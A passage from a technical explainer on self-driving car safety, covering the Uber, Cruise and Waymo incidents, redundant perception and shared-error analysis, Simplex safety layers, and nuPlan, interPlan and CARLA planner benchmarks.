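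Perception errors used up the first 4.4 seconds. The trigger then delayed the response by another second, and the choice of manoeuvre ruled out hard braking that could have made the impact less severe. Removing the delay alone would not have helped much. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the emergency began. If it had started braking at once under the 5 m/s³ jerk limit, it would still have hit her at more than 50 km/h. Under the 20 m/s³ limit Uber later adopted, with the same maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², the impact would have been below 40 km/h.

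The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which would have been an independent layer, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not choose between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. In 17 of them, its system slowed the car enough for her to get clear, and in the other three the car hit her at under 16 km/h. Volvo assumed perfect sensing, so this is a favourable estimate.

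The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and that Uber's poor safety management contributed. Uber then removed the delay, kept an object's movement history when its classification changed, and left Volvo's braking switched on. Uber reported no rise in false alarms without the delay, but at that point it was testing at 40 km/h or less.

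Braking too late to prevent a collision can still greatly reduce the harm. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to Waymo's statement, as reported in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026), the car had slowed from 17 miles an hour to less than six before contact. Slowing that much removes at least 87% of a car's kinetic energy. The child had minor injuries, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026), and the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating.

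### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The engineering consultancy Exponent studied the crash for an inquiry Cruise commissioned. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the Cruise car could not have predicted the accident and found that it slowed slightly just before hitting the woman.

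After the car had stopped, its software classified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over with the woman pinned between the wheels, Fortune (2024) reported. It dragged her about 20 feet (six metres), a distance Cruise confirmed in its summary of the inquiry.

In the Cruise crash, the trigger worked, since the car detected a collision and responded, but its picture of the scene was wrong. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists three errors from Exponent's analysis: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was mistaken about its own position. Pulling over after a bump on the side is reasonable because it clears the lane. But moving off after a collision is only safe if nobody is under the car, and a proof that the car can reach the kerb does not show that. The choice of manoeuvre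 therefore also needed a safeguard against bad information.

Exponent's findings became public in a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Dan Luu read five press stories about that report, then skimmed the report itself, and thought four of the writers had probably not read it. His notes still support the basic sequence, in which the car hit the woman, stopped, and then moved again with her underneath.

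Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and the updated software keeps them stationary in similar cases, according to Fortune (2023). The change blocks lanes more often but lowers the risk of dragging someone. It helps only if the car recognises a similar case, and in October the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact. A more cautious rule would keep the car still after any collision until it could confirm that the space underneath was clear.

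### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut, 2025

Stopping in place can also cause problems. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights flashing. Some were in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service.

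Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. A car that is unsure can also ask a remote human to confirm its choice, which the company calls a confirmation check, according to Hoodline (2025). During the power cut, Waymo could not keep up with the requests. It then told the fleet to pull over and park, and returned the cars to their depots in waves, according to the statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive.

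By Waymo's account, the cars recognised the dark lights and had a suitable rule for them. The trigger failed because it sent too many questions to people, and waiting in place failed because it is tolerable for a few seconds but not for many minutes. This account may be incomplete. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, so some cars may have lost contact with the staff meant to help them.

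A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and ten people answer requests, each handling two a minute. In normal traffic, each car asks once every two hours, which makes about seven requests a minute, within the team's limit of 20. In a power cut, each car reaches a traffic light that is out every two minutes and asks at one in ten of them, so it asks after every 20 minutes of driving. The team can still answer only 20 cars a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 40 minutes. It spends half of that time waiting, so about 400 cars are standing still at any moment.

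Hiring more people would help, but the team would have to be large enough for the city's worst hour. A better safeguard is to let each car clear the junction before it asks, or apply the four-way-stop rule without confirmation when many lights are out. Waymo said its cars handled 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the cars that got stuck. Waymo's update is giving the cars more information about regional power cuts, so they should have less need to ask about each light.

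### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Slowing down can also be too weak a response. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas. According to Motor1, it slowed down but did not stop before the water. Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in May and added weather restrictions to its maps. This change keeps cars away from flooded roads, so a fallback does not have to handle deep water at the last moment.

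The next recall, in June, covered 3,871 cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones. Motor1 counted at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that the cars drove past ramp-closure signs, and Geo News reported that they had not recognised the signs. A rule against entering closed roads cannot help if the car does not detect that the road is closed. Waymo kept its cars off all freeways while it worked on a fix.

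A simple rule can still fail on the road. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin, so the company installed a fix across its fleet in November 2025 and recalled the software in December. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after it was installed, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. NHTSA has not yet established whether the cars fail to recognise the buses or recognise them and drive past anyway.

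## Redundant perception channels and the problem of shared errors

An envelope with a school-bus rule could stop a Waymo car that recognises the bus and proposes to pass it anyway, but no rule can respond to a bus that the perception system did not report.

Developers build several perception channels into a car, each a set of sensors and software that can describe the surroundings without the others. The benefit depends mostly on how often the channels go wrong at the same time.

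### Misses and ghosts

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divide dangerous sensing errors into misses, in which the sensing system treats a dangerous situation as safe, and ghosts, in which it treats a safe situation as dangerous. Overlooking a car parked on the far side of the road is an error but not a miss, because the situation is safe with or without the car. Misjudging the speed of a detected van can be a miss, because the safety check may then accept a plan it should reject.

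Many perception errors do no harm because, as *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a paper with Mobileye co-authors, points out, an error can cause a collision only if it occurs in a critical driving situation. Using recordings from German motorways, the paper estimates that the perception error rate must stay below 10⁻⁵ for a car to drive a million hours between collisions.

Published error rates also depend on what a company counts. On its safety methodology page, Mobileye defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash. This excludes cases where a car misjudges a dangerous situation but doesn't crash, so the same channel has a lower error rate under this definition than if every miss counted.

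Combining perception channels involves a trade-off between missed hazards and false detections. If the car brakes whenever any channel detects danger, it misses a hazard only when every channel does, but a false detection in any one channel makes it brake.

Suppose each of three channels misses a danger once in 100,000 hours and reports one that isn't there once in 1,000 hours. Suppose also that the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one channel doesn't change the probability of an error in another.

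| Condition for braking | Misses | Ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Only one channel fitted, and it reports danger | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| At least one of three reports danger | 1 in a million billion hours | 1 in 333 hours |
| At least two of three report danger | 1 in 3.3 billion hours | 1 in 333,000 hours |
| All three report danger | 1 in 33,000 hours | 1 in a billion hours |

A fleet of 4,000 cars driving ten hours a day would brake for 120 nonexistent objects a day if a report from one of the three channels were enough to trigger braking. Requiring reports from two channels would reduce this to about one every eight days. Compared with a single channel, the two-report rule makes both false detections and missed objects rarer, whereas requiring one report or all three reduces one type of error but increases the other.

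### The vote of three subsystems

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used the two-of-three rule in their 2017 design. Three subsystems, each built separately on a different technology, classify the situation as safe or dangerous, and the car treats it as safe if at least two classify it as safe.

They do not assume that the errors are fully independent. They call two errors *c*-approximately independent if

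P(both occur) ≤ *c* × P(one occurs) × P(the other occurs)

With *c* = 1, the two errors coincide no more often than they would by chance, but with *c* = 10 they may coincide ten times as often.

The vote misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Three subsystems form three pairs, so if each subsystem misses with probability *p* or less, the vote's miss probability is at most 3*cp*². The same bound holds for ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most 6*cp*². With *p* at one in 100,000 hours and *c* at 1, the bound is about 3 missed dangers in 10 billion hours. This is slightly pessimistic because it counts two misses in the same hour as a joint miss, even if they happened forty minutes apart.

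The paper's target for sensing is also one dangerous error in a billion hours, and testing the whole system to that level would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year. With *c* = 1, the bound meets the target if each subsystem errs at most once in about 77,000 hours, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that roughly 100,000 hours of data would be enough if each subsystem is tested separately. The required time between errors grows with the square root of *c*, so at *c* = 10 each subsystem could err only once in about 245,000 hours.

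### What a small shared error does

A common-cause failure happens when one cause makes supposedly independent parts fail together. If each subsystem still misses once in 100,000 hours, but 1% of those misses have a cause that affects all three, the vote misses at least once in 10 million hours. That rate is a hundred times the paper's target. In the paper's terms, *c* is about 1,000.

Improving the subsystems helps less than the formula predicts. If engineers cut each subsystem's miss rate tenfold and 1% of misses are still common to all three, the vote's misses from independent errors fall a hundredfold, but its misses from shared errors fall only tenfold, to one in 100 million hours. At the original miss rate, the vote could meet the target only if fewer than one in 10,000 of a subsystem's misses were common to all three.

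Testing the subsystems separately cannot reveal this problem, because *c* depends on the errors they make together. Testers would have to run them on the same recordings and count joint errors. At the target rate, joint errors are so rare that this would take about a billion hours, which is the amount of testing that the vote was meant to avoid. The reduction in testing therefore comes from the independence assumption as much as from the extra sensors.

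*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety process behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In the paper's simplified example, a camera, a lidar and a radar vote on whether to brake for a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors missed the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times.

Zero misses in 1,000 encounters do not prove a miss rate of zero, so the estimate adds one miss and two encounters to each count. That gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the vote fails with probability

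*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Without separate results for each sensor, Werling and colleagues would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the calculated failure rate, a hundred times more data. They state that they assume independence "in this first analysis". Their example gives only how many pedestrians each sensor missed, and those totals are also consistent with a much higher failure rate. If the one pedestrian missed by the second sensor was also one of the two missed by the third, the vote failed once in 1,000 encounters, about 90 times the calculated rate.

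### Mobileye's camera channel and radar-lidar channel

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a design with two perception channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar. Each channel must detect everything relevant and build a complete model of the scene by itself, and the company has built development cars that drive on each alone. Many other systems instead use sensors with different strengths, such as measuring distance or reading signs, and merge their data into one model.

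Mobileye expects redundant perception channels to cut the testing needed after a software update from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands. It reasons that the chance of both channels missing an object is the product of their individual chances. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes the same argument with two sensing systems that each fail once in 10,000 hours and would fail together once in 100 million hours. If 1% of the failures were common to both, they would fail together about once in a million hours.

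Inside each channel, Mobileye also uses different algorithms for the same task. For example, one algorithm finds vehicles by their appearance in a single image, and another by triangulating between several cameras. This protects against a flaw in one algorithm but not against mud on the lenses.

With only two perception channels, there is no majority to settle a disagreement. If the camera channel detects a stopped car and the radar-lidar channel detects nothing in the lane, the software has to accept a higher risk of either missing real obstacles or reacting to false ones. *The Safety Shell* describes a design that compares two different perception systems and switches to the fallback when they disagree. The design's main drawback is that different systems often disagree about things that don't matter, and those disagreements stop the car.

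In a later presentation, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and its technology chief, Shalev-Schwartz, describe a vote among camera, radar and lidar. Their example is a car following another vehicle, where some sensors indicate that the car should brake hard and others do not. They also defend training each sensor's software separately rather than feeding all the sensors into one large network.

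Their argument uses a synthetic example in which three signals each give the wrong answer with probability ε. Two signals, representing radar and lidar, are easy to read, while the third, representing the camera, is scrambled and takes a long time to learn. A network trained on all three at once first learns the two easy signals. When they disagree, it can only guess, so its error stays at ε. Training a separate network for each signal and taking a majority vote reduces the error to about 3ε², or about three in a million if ε is one in 1,000.

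The example is a fair warning about training, but the merged network does not stay stuck forever. The stated delay is long, equal to the time needed to learn the camera signal alone divided by ε. The example also assumes that the three errors are independent, so it cannot show that errors in real sensors are independent.

### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Voting works for yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake, but not for questions such as where the lane runs, because three systems can give three different answers. Their average can be worse than any one of them. At a fork, one system may follow the left branch and another the right, and the average path leads into the barrier between the branches.

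Mobileye's method for such choices uses three systems. The Primary predicts where the lane is, and the Guardian checks whether that prediction is valid. The Fallback makes its own prediction, which the car uses if the Guardian rejects the Primary's. As with Sha's sorting program, the Guardian only has to check an answer, which can be easier than producing one.

The car ends up with a wrong lane in three cases:

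- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it.
- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects it, and the Fallback is wrong too.
- The Primary is right, but the Guardian rejects it and the Fallback is wrong.

Each case contains at least two failures. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (2025) reports the same point from Shashua's talk. If each system fails independently with probability ε, the probabilities of the cases add up to 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority vote of three equally reliable systems. If each system fails once in 1,000 hours, the car would use a wrong lane about three times in a million hours.

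The Fallback here is a second description of the road. A Guardian that rejects a correct lane does little harm as long as the Fallback's lane is also correct, because the car continues without braking. The scheme is therefore less sensitive to false alarms than one that stops the car after every rejection.

The Guardian's independence from the Primary matters most. If both were trained on the same examples, and the Guardian therefore accepts one in ten of the Primary's mistakes, the car follows a wrong lane at least once in 10,000 hours. That is about 33 times the rate calculated by assuming their errors are independent.

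### How independent are the channels?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support their assumption with reasoning about sensors and give no measured correlations. Radar works well in bad weather, where cameras have trouble, but it can react to irrelevant metal objects that don't affect cameras. Fog degrades both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to produce ghosts from particles in the air. Their analysis counts misses and ghosts separately, so these two errors would not count as a joint failure.

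They also argue that a lidar detecting obstacles that aren't there in fog would make the car drive slowly, which would make an unnecessary stop less dangerous. Under a majority vote, though, the lidar cannot slow the car by itself. Another subsystem has to detect danger too, or the software needs a separate rule for poor visibility.

Bad conditions can raise *c* even if no single cause makes the sensors fail at the same moment. Suppose all three subsystems miss only in the worst 1% of hours, but independently within those hours. A subsystem that misses once in 100,000 hours overall then misses once in 1,000 of the bad ones. Any given pair misses together once in a million bad hours, which is once in 100 million hours of all driving. So *c* is 100, and the vote misses thirty times as often as the target allows.

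Channels with different sensors can also share errors from other sources, such as their training labels. Mobileye's presentation describes automatic labelling, in which powerful offline software, helped by an expensive lidar, marks objects in recorded drives for training. If both channels learned from such labels and the software missed overturned trailers, neither channel would learn to detect them, even though cameras and lidar measure different things.

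A shared map can also cause both perception channels to make the same error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe using the map to work out where an object in a camera image stands on the road. In their example, a car is driving at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If that vehicle is in the car's lane, the car has to brake at 3 m/s² immediately, but if it is on the side of the road, the car does not. The two positions can be only 5 metres apart. If roadworks have moved the lanes and the map is out of date, both channels could measure the vehicle's position correctly and still place it outside the lane. Mobileye collects map data from many ordinary cars, which shortens the time a map stays out of date, but both channels still depend on the map.

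Errors introduced after perception affect every channel too. In the Tempe crash, the tracking software failed after the radar had detected the woman, so a second set of sensors feeding the same software might not have helped. Voting on sensor readings also doesn't protect against a wrong braking limit in the distance formula.

Software engineers encountered this problem long before self-driving cars. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students at two American universities independently write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. They ran all 27 on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than if the failures had been independent. The programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

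The experiment's results do not transfer directly to a camera and a radar, which differ physically in a way that the 27 student programs do not. The programs are more like two neural networks that interpret the same images. But the experiment shows that separate development is not evidence of independence, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on separate development as well as on different technologies.

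Developers can measure how often two channels fail together if errors are frequent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives an example of two detectors with different camera inputs that each find 85% of objects, and calls for test results showing that their failures are independent. Independent detectors would both miss about 22 or 23 of every 1,000 objects. If testers found 60 joint misses per 1,000, *c*, the ratio of observed to expected joint misses, would be about 2.7.

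That measurement is weak evidence about rare errors, however. Two detectors that each miss 15% of objects cannot have a *c* above 6.7, because they can both miss the same object at most 15% of the time. At one miss in 100,000 hours, *c* could be as high as 100,000. The everyday misses may come from small, distant objects and be nearly independent, while the rare, serious ones may come from a strange scene that confuses every detector.

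### Perception Simplex

Perception Simplex applies the Simplex idea to perception instead of control. It pairs a learned detector that engineers cannot verify with a simple one that they can. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) describes this earlier design and extends it.

The learned part drives the car. The safety layer uses a conventional lidar algorithm that groups distance measurements into obstacles, without a neural network. Geometry determines what it must be able to find. An obstacle at distance *x* is certain to be detected if its height *y* satisfies

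*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Distant obstacles have to be taller, because the gaps between laser beams widen with distance.

This guarantee sets a maximum safe speed. With invented values of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1 metres, the detector is certain to find an obstacle 60 centimetres high at 50 metres. A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within that distance from speeds up to about 18 m/s (65 km/h). For an obstacle 30 centimetres high, the guaranteed distance is 20 metres and the maximum safe speed falls to about 11 m/s (39 km/h).

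If the learned part misses an obstacle that matters, the safety layer brakes the car to a full stop. The guarantee covers whether an obstacle exists, not what it is, and assumes obstacles do not move. It also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, since these leave more room to stop, but not for a pedestrian who steps out from the side.

The safety layer also has no information about lanes, so it may stop for an obstacle beside the car's path. The detection is correct, but this is still a ghost under the RSS definition because the system treats a safe situation as dangerous.

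### Letting the two layers share information

Synergistic Simplex reduces these needless stops by letting the layers exchange information. When the safety layer detects a dangerous plan, it first sends the obstacle's position to the learned planner, which then makes a new plan. The safety layer brakes only if the new plan also fails the test. It also uses the learned part's estimate of the lane edges to decide how to respond to an obstacle, braking for one in the car's own lane, releasing the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignoring anything farther away.

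Safety standards normally forbid a verified layer from using unverified information. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable if the information comes from a function that neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. Lane detection meets this condition in their system. They prohibit using earlier processing steps that also supply the detector, because one fault there could disable both the detector and its backup.

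According to their analysis, Synergistic Simplex can be less safe than Perception Simplex when lane detection and the learned obstacle detector both fail. Suppose that a lane fault makes the car unsafe half the time, an undetected obstacle does so half the time, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer half the time. When both fail, the car becomes unsafe in 75% of cases without a safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex. If only the obstacle detector fails, both designs keep the car safe within their assumptions.

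Bansal and colleagues tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator, with TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model, as the learned part. To simulate a missed obstacle, they recorded the model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a stationary obstacle present. They ran each configuration ten times, in clear daylight and without traffic. The version of Synergistic Simplex in these runs had only the lane information, because TransFuser++ cannot accept external constraints.

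| Result over ten runs | Learned model alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex, lane information only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: time for completed routes | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

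When the obstacle was in the car's lane, both safety layers prevented every collision, but no run completed the route, because the test ended when the car stopped. When the obstacle was in the next lane, lane information raised the number of completed routes from one to seven. The learned model finished fastest, partly because it drove faster than the speed at which the safety layer could guarantee a stop.

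The team tested the request for a new plan in nuPlan, another simulator, using a planner that accepts constraints. With the obstacle in its lane, the car completed 29 of 39 routes. It succeeded when the planner began changing lanes before the car reached the zone where the safety layer had to brake. No experiment combined both exchanges in one driving system.

The replayed commands test the response to a missed obstacle well, but they don't show how often real networks miss one or what else fails at the same time. Bansal and colleagues assume that the sensors work and that the lane estimates are correct. TransFuser++ uses lidar as well as cameras, and the safety layer depends entirely on lidar, so a lidar fault could affect both. The lane estimate and the obstacle detections also come from the same learned model. Neither output is computed from the other, which satisfies the condition in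 the proof, but one misleading scene could corrupt both. If the model overlooked a stopped lorry and placed the lane edge on the wrong side of it, the safety layer would detect the lorry, assign it to the next lane, and only release the throttle.

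## Tests of learned planners with and without a rule layer

Bansal and colleagues forced their learned model to miss an obstacle. Other researchers count how many of a planner's own mistakes a rule layer prevents. Most of their results come from the nuPlan, interPlan, NAVSIM and CARLA tests.

### What the four tests simulate

nuPlan draws on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, explain that each test starts from a recorded moment and lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives a detailed map and the recorded position, heading and speed of every object, so it never has to interpret sensor data. In the non-reactive version, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. In the reactive version, other vehicles use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the car-following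 formula, and brake if the car is ahead of them. Pedestrians repeat their recordings in both versions.

Each scene gets a score from 0 to 100, which is a weighted average of time to collision, progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort, multiplied by penalties. An at-fault collision, leaving the road, driving the wrong way or making no progress usually reduces the score to zero. Most researchers report results on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenes of 14 types.

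Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues built interPlan by altering nuPlan scenes, as described in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024). Its 80 scenes include roadworks, crashed cars, parked vehicles, pedestrians who step out as the car approaches, and destinations that require lane changes. Some of the simulated drivers brake as soon as the car enters their lane, while more assertive ones react only once it has fully merged. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero, even if it waits safely.

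NAVSIM uses real camera and lidar recordings, so it also tests perception. The model plans the next four seconds, and the test scores that plan against the recorded scene. Sural and Rajkumar (2026) report in *DriveSafer* that a plan scores zero if it hits a moving road user, leaves the drivable area or departs from the intended direction. Other road users do not react, and the test cannot measure whether the car would recover from its own drift. Guan and colleagues report that NAVSIM sometimes ranks planners differently from tests in which the car actually drives.

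CARLA is a simulator with artificial streets, simulated sensors and traffic that can react. The car drives whole routes, so its errors can build up. The driving score is the share of the route the car completes, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each violation. Researchers also report the success rate, the share of routes the car finishes in time without a violation. Bench2Drive is a set of 220 short CARLA routes with common hazards. Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of CARLA routes, and each pair presents the same hazard once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones. Guan and colleagues caution that good results in CARLA may not carry over to real roads.

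### The rule-based planner that won in 2023

When Dauner and colleagues compared planners on nuPlan in 2023, IDM, a formula more than twenty years old, scored 77 on the reactive version of Val14. The best learned planner scored 72, and two others scored 50 and 55.

Their own planner, PDM-Closed, extends IDM. It follows the centre of the lane and generates 15 candidate trajectories, one for each combination of five target speeds and three sideways positions. It assumes all other road users will keep their current speed and direction, simulates each candidate for four seconds, and picks the one with the highest score. If even that one would collide within two seconds, the car brakes hard. PDM-Closed scored 92.

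A version with an added neural network won that year's nuPlan challenge against 24 other entries. The network changed only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, and the simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the network had no effect on the driving. It was added because the challenge also rewarded planners for predicting the human driver's path. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the nuPlan team's account, reports that the next three entries combined a learned model with an optimiser, a collision check or game theory. It concludes that learned planners needed this extra processing to drive.

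The 2023 result overstates what hand-written rules can do. PDM-Closed ranks its candidates with a formula that closely resembles nuPlan's score, so it picks the plan that would score highest on the test. The score is also an imperfect measure of good driving. Human drivers' recorded paths score 94 on the non-reactive version but only 80 on the reactive one, probably because a recording can't respond to traffic that moves differently from the original drive.

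PDM-Closed also cannot change lanes, which Val14 hardly ever requires. It scored 42 on interPlan, which was still the best result among the existing planners that Hallgarten and colleagues tested. The learned ones scored between 4 and 25. In the lane-change scenes, PDM-Closed scored 62 without ever reaching the target lane. It scored zero in the scenes with crashed cars.

Hallgarten and colleagues also examined the 51 scenes in Val14 where PDM-Closed scored below 60. Twenty of the low scores came from simulation errors, in which the car started off the road or too close to an obstacle, or an object suddenly appeared in front of it. In eight more scenes, simulated drivers behaved unrealistically, for example by running a red light. So over half of these scores are poor measures of the planner's ability.

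### How learned planners have caught up

The table shows newer results that Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, collected alongside those of their own system.

| Planner | Type | Val14, non-reactive | Val14, reactive | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 75.6 | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.8 | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 82.4 | 24.7 |
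| FlowDrive | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | not reported | 93.8 | not reported |
| FlowDrive with post-processing | Learned, with rules | 94.8 | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Learned and rule-based, with a shared check | 95.6 | 94.2 | 54.1 |

Diffusion Planner, a network that gradually turns random noise into a path, beats IDM by 14 points in non-reactive scenes and by 5 in reactive ones, but trails it by more than 6 points on interPlan. In tests by Hallgarten and colleagues, IDM scored zero on interPlan wherever the car had to get past an obstacle, and earned its points by stopping for pedestrians and staying safely in the wrong lane. FlowDrive, a newer learned planner, beats IDM on interPlan as well, so not all learned planners share Diffusion Planner's weakness there.

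GIGAFLOW outscored PDM-Closed in reactive traffic without a separate rule layer. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation, driving among copies of itself, without nuPlan data. The result contradicts the claim that a learned planner needs rules to do well on ordinary nuPlan scenes, but it is hard to check because the model is not public.

### Mosaic: two planners and one check

Mosaic runs PDM-Closed and FlowDrive with its post-processing side by side. In each cycle, both propose a trajectory, and a shared checker rejects any that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, assuming that other road users keep their speed and direction. A formula then scores the remaining proposals for safety, progress and comfort, and the car follows the one that scores higher. If the checker rejects both, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

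The checker tests only for collisions. Road edges and wrong-way driving affect only the score, so a path that leaves the road can pass, and the car may follow it if the other planner has no better path. The emergency stop does not have to pass any check, unlike the stored fallback plans in the black-box version of Simplex.

Le Large and colleagues switched parts of the system off and counted what happened in the 1,118 reactive scenes.

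| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Scenes scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its original check | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive with its original check | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive with the shared check | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners with the shared check | 16 | 17 |

In Mosaic, the shared check prevents collisions. The second planner doesn't prevent any more, but it reduces the number of scenes that score zero by offering another way forward. The checker rejected PDM-Closed in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive in 0.37%, but both at once in only 0.12%. When it rejected at least one proposal, the other was usable about five times out of six, so the car seldom had to make an emergency stop. However, in four of the 14 types of scene, choosing between planners gave Mosaic a slightly worse score than the better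 planner would have had alone.

It is less clear why the shared check does better than the original ones. Each planner's own check worked only below 5 m/s and braked at 4.05 m/s². Mosaic's check works at every speed and brakes at 8 m/s², which cuts the stopping distance at 10 m/s from 12.3 metres to 6.3. Le Large and colleagues tested both changes together, so it is unclear how many of the prevented collisions are due to better checking and how many to harder braking. A run with the new check and the old braking would have separated the two effects. The distinction matters on real roads, because nuPlan's model of the car ignores tyre grip and a wet road may not allow braking at 8 m/s².

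Le Large and colleagues also examined the 16 remaining collisions. Five scenes began in or just before an unavoidable collision, and five contained ghost or unstable detections that nuPlan treats as real objects. In two, the other vehicle caused the crash but the simulator counted it as the planner's fault. Only the last four reflect limits of the check itself, mainly its assumption that others keep their speed and direction, along with noise in the recorded data. A better checker could therefore prevent very few more collisions on Val14.

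interPlan leaves more room. Mosaic scored 54.1 there, about 10 points more than FlowDrive with post-processing. In the scenes with crashed cars, both planners scored zero on their own, yet Mosaic averaged 29.8 by switching between them. That average covers ten scenes, and one scene is worth more than a point of the overall interPlan score, so a few lucky outcomes could account for a good part of the lead.

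### Five rules around an end-to-end model

Mosaic's planners were given exact object positions. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) placed rules around TransFuser v6, an end-to-end model that must instead interpret data from simulated cameras, lidar and radar. "Neuro-symbolic" here means that a neural network proposes a command and explicit rules limit it.

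The guard's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply for the current speed. Each rule sets a limit on either the throttle and brake or the steering, and the guard changes the command as little as those limits allow. If the model outputs 40% throttle and a slight left turn, and the strictest rule requires at least 30% braking, the car brakes at 30% and still turns left.

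The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance based on RSS, but leaves out the allowance for accelerating during the response time. It can use this shorter distance because the guard blocks the throttle whenever an obstacle on the path isn't clearly pulling away.

The guard gets scene information from the same model it checks, so the two can share errors. One part of the obstacle rule avoids this by using radar to detect anything solid on the planned path, however the model classifies it. In one test, TransFuser v6 accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard stopped the car.

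| Routes | Success rate without the guard | With the guard | Driving score without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar objects | 70.7% | 81.3% | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Fail2Drive, familiar objects | 93.3% | 92.3% | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Bench2Drive | 99.0% | 94.8% | 94.5 | 89 |

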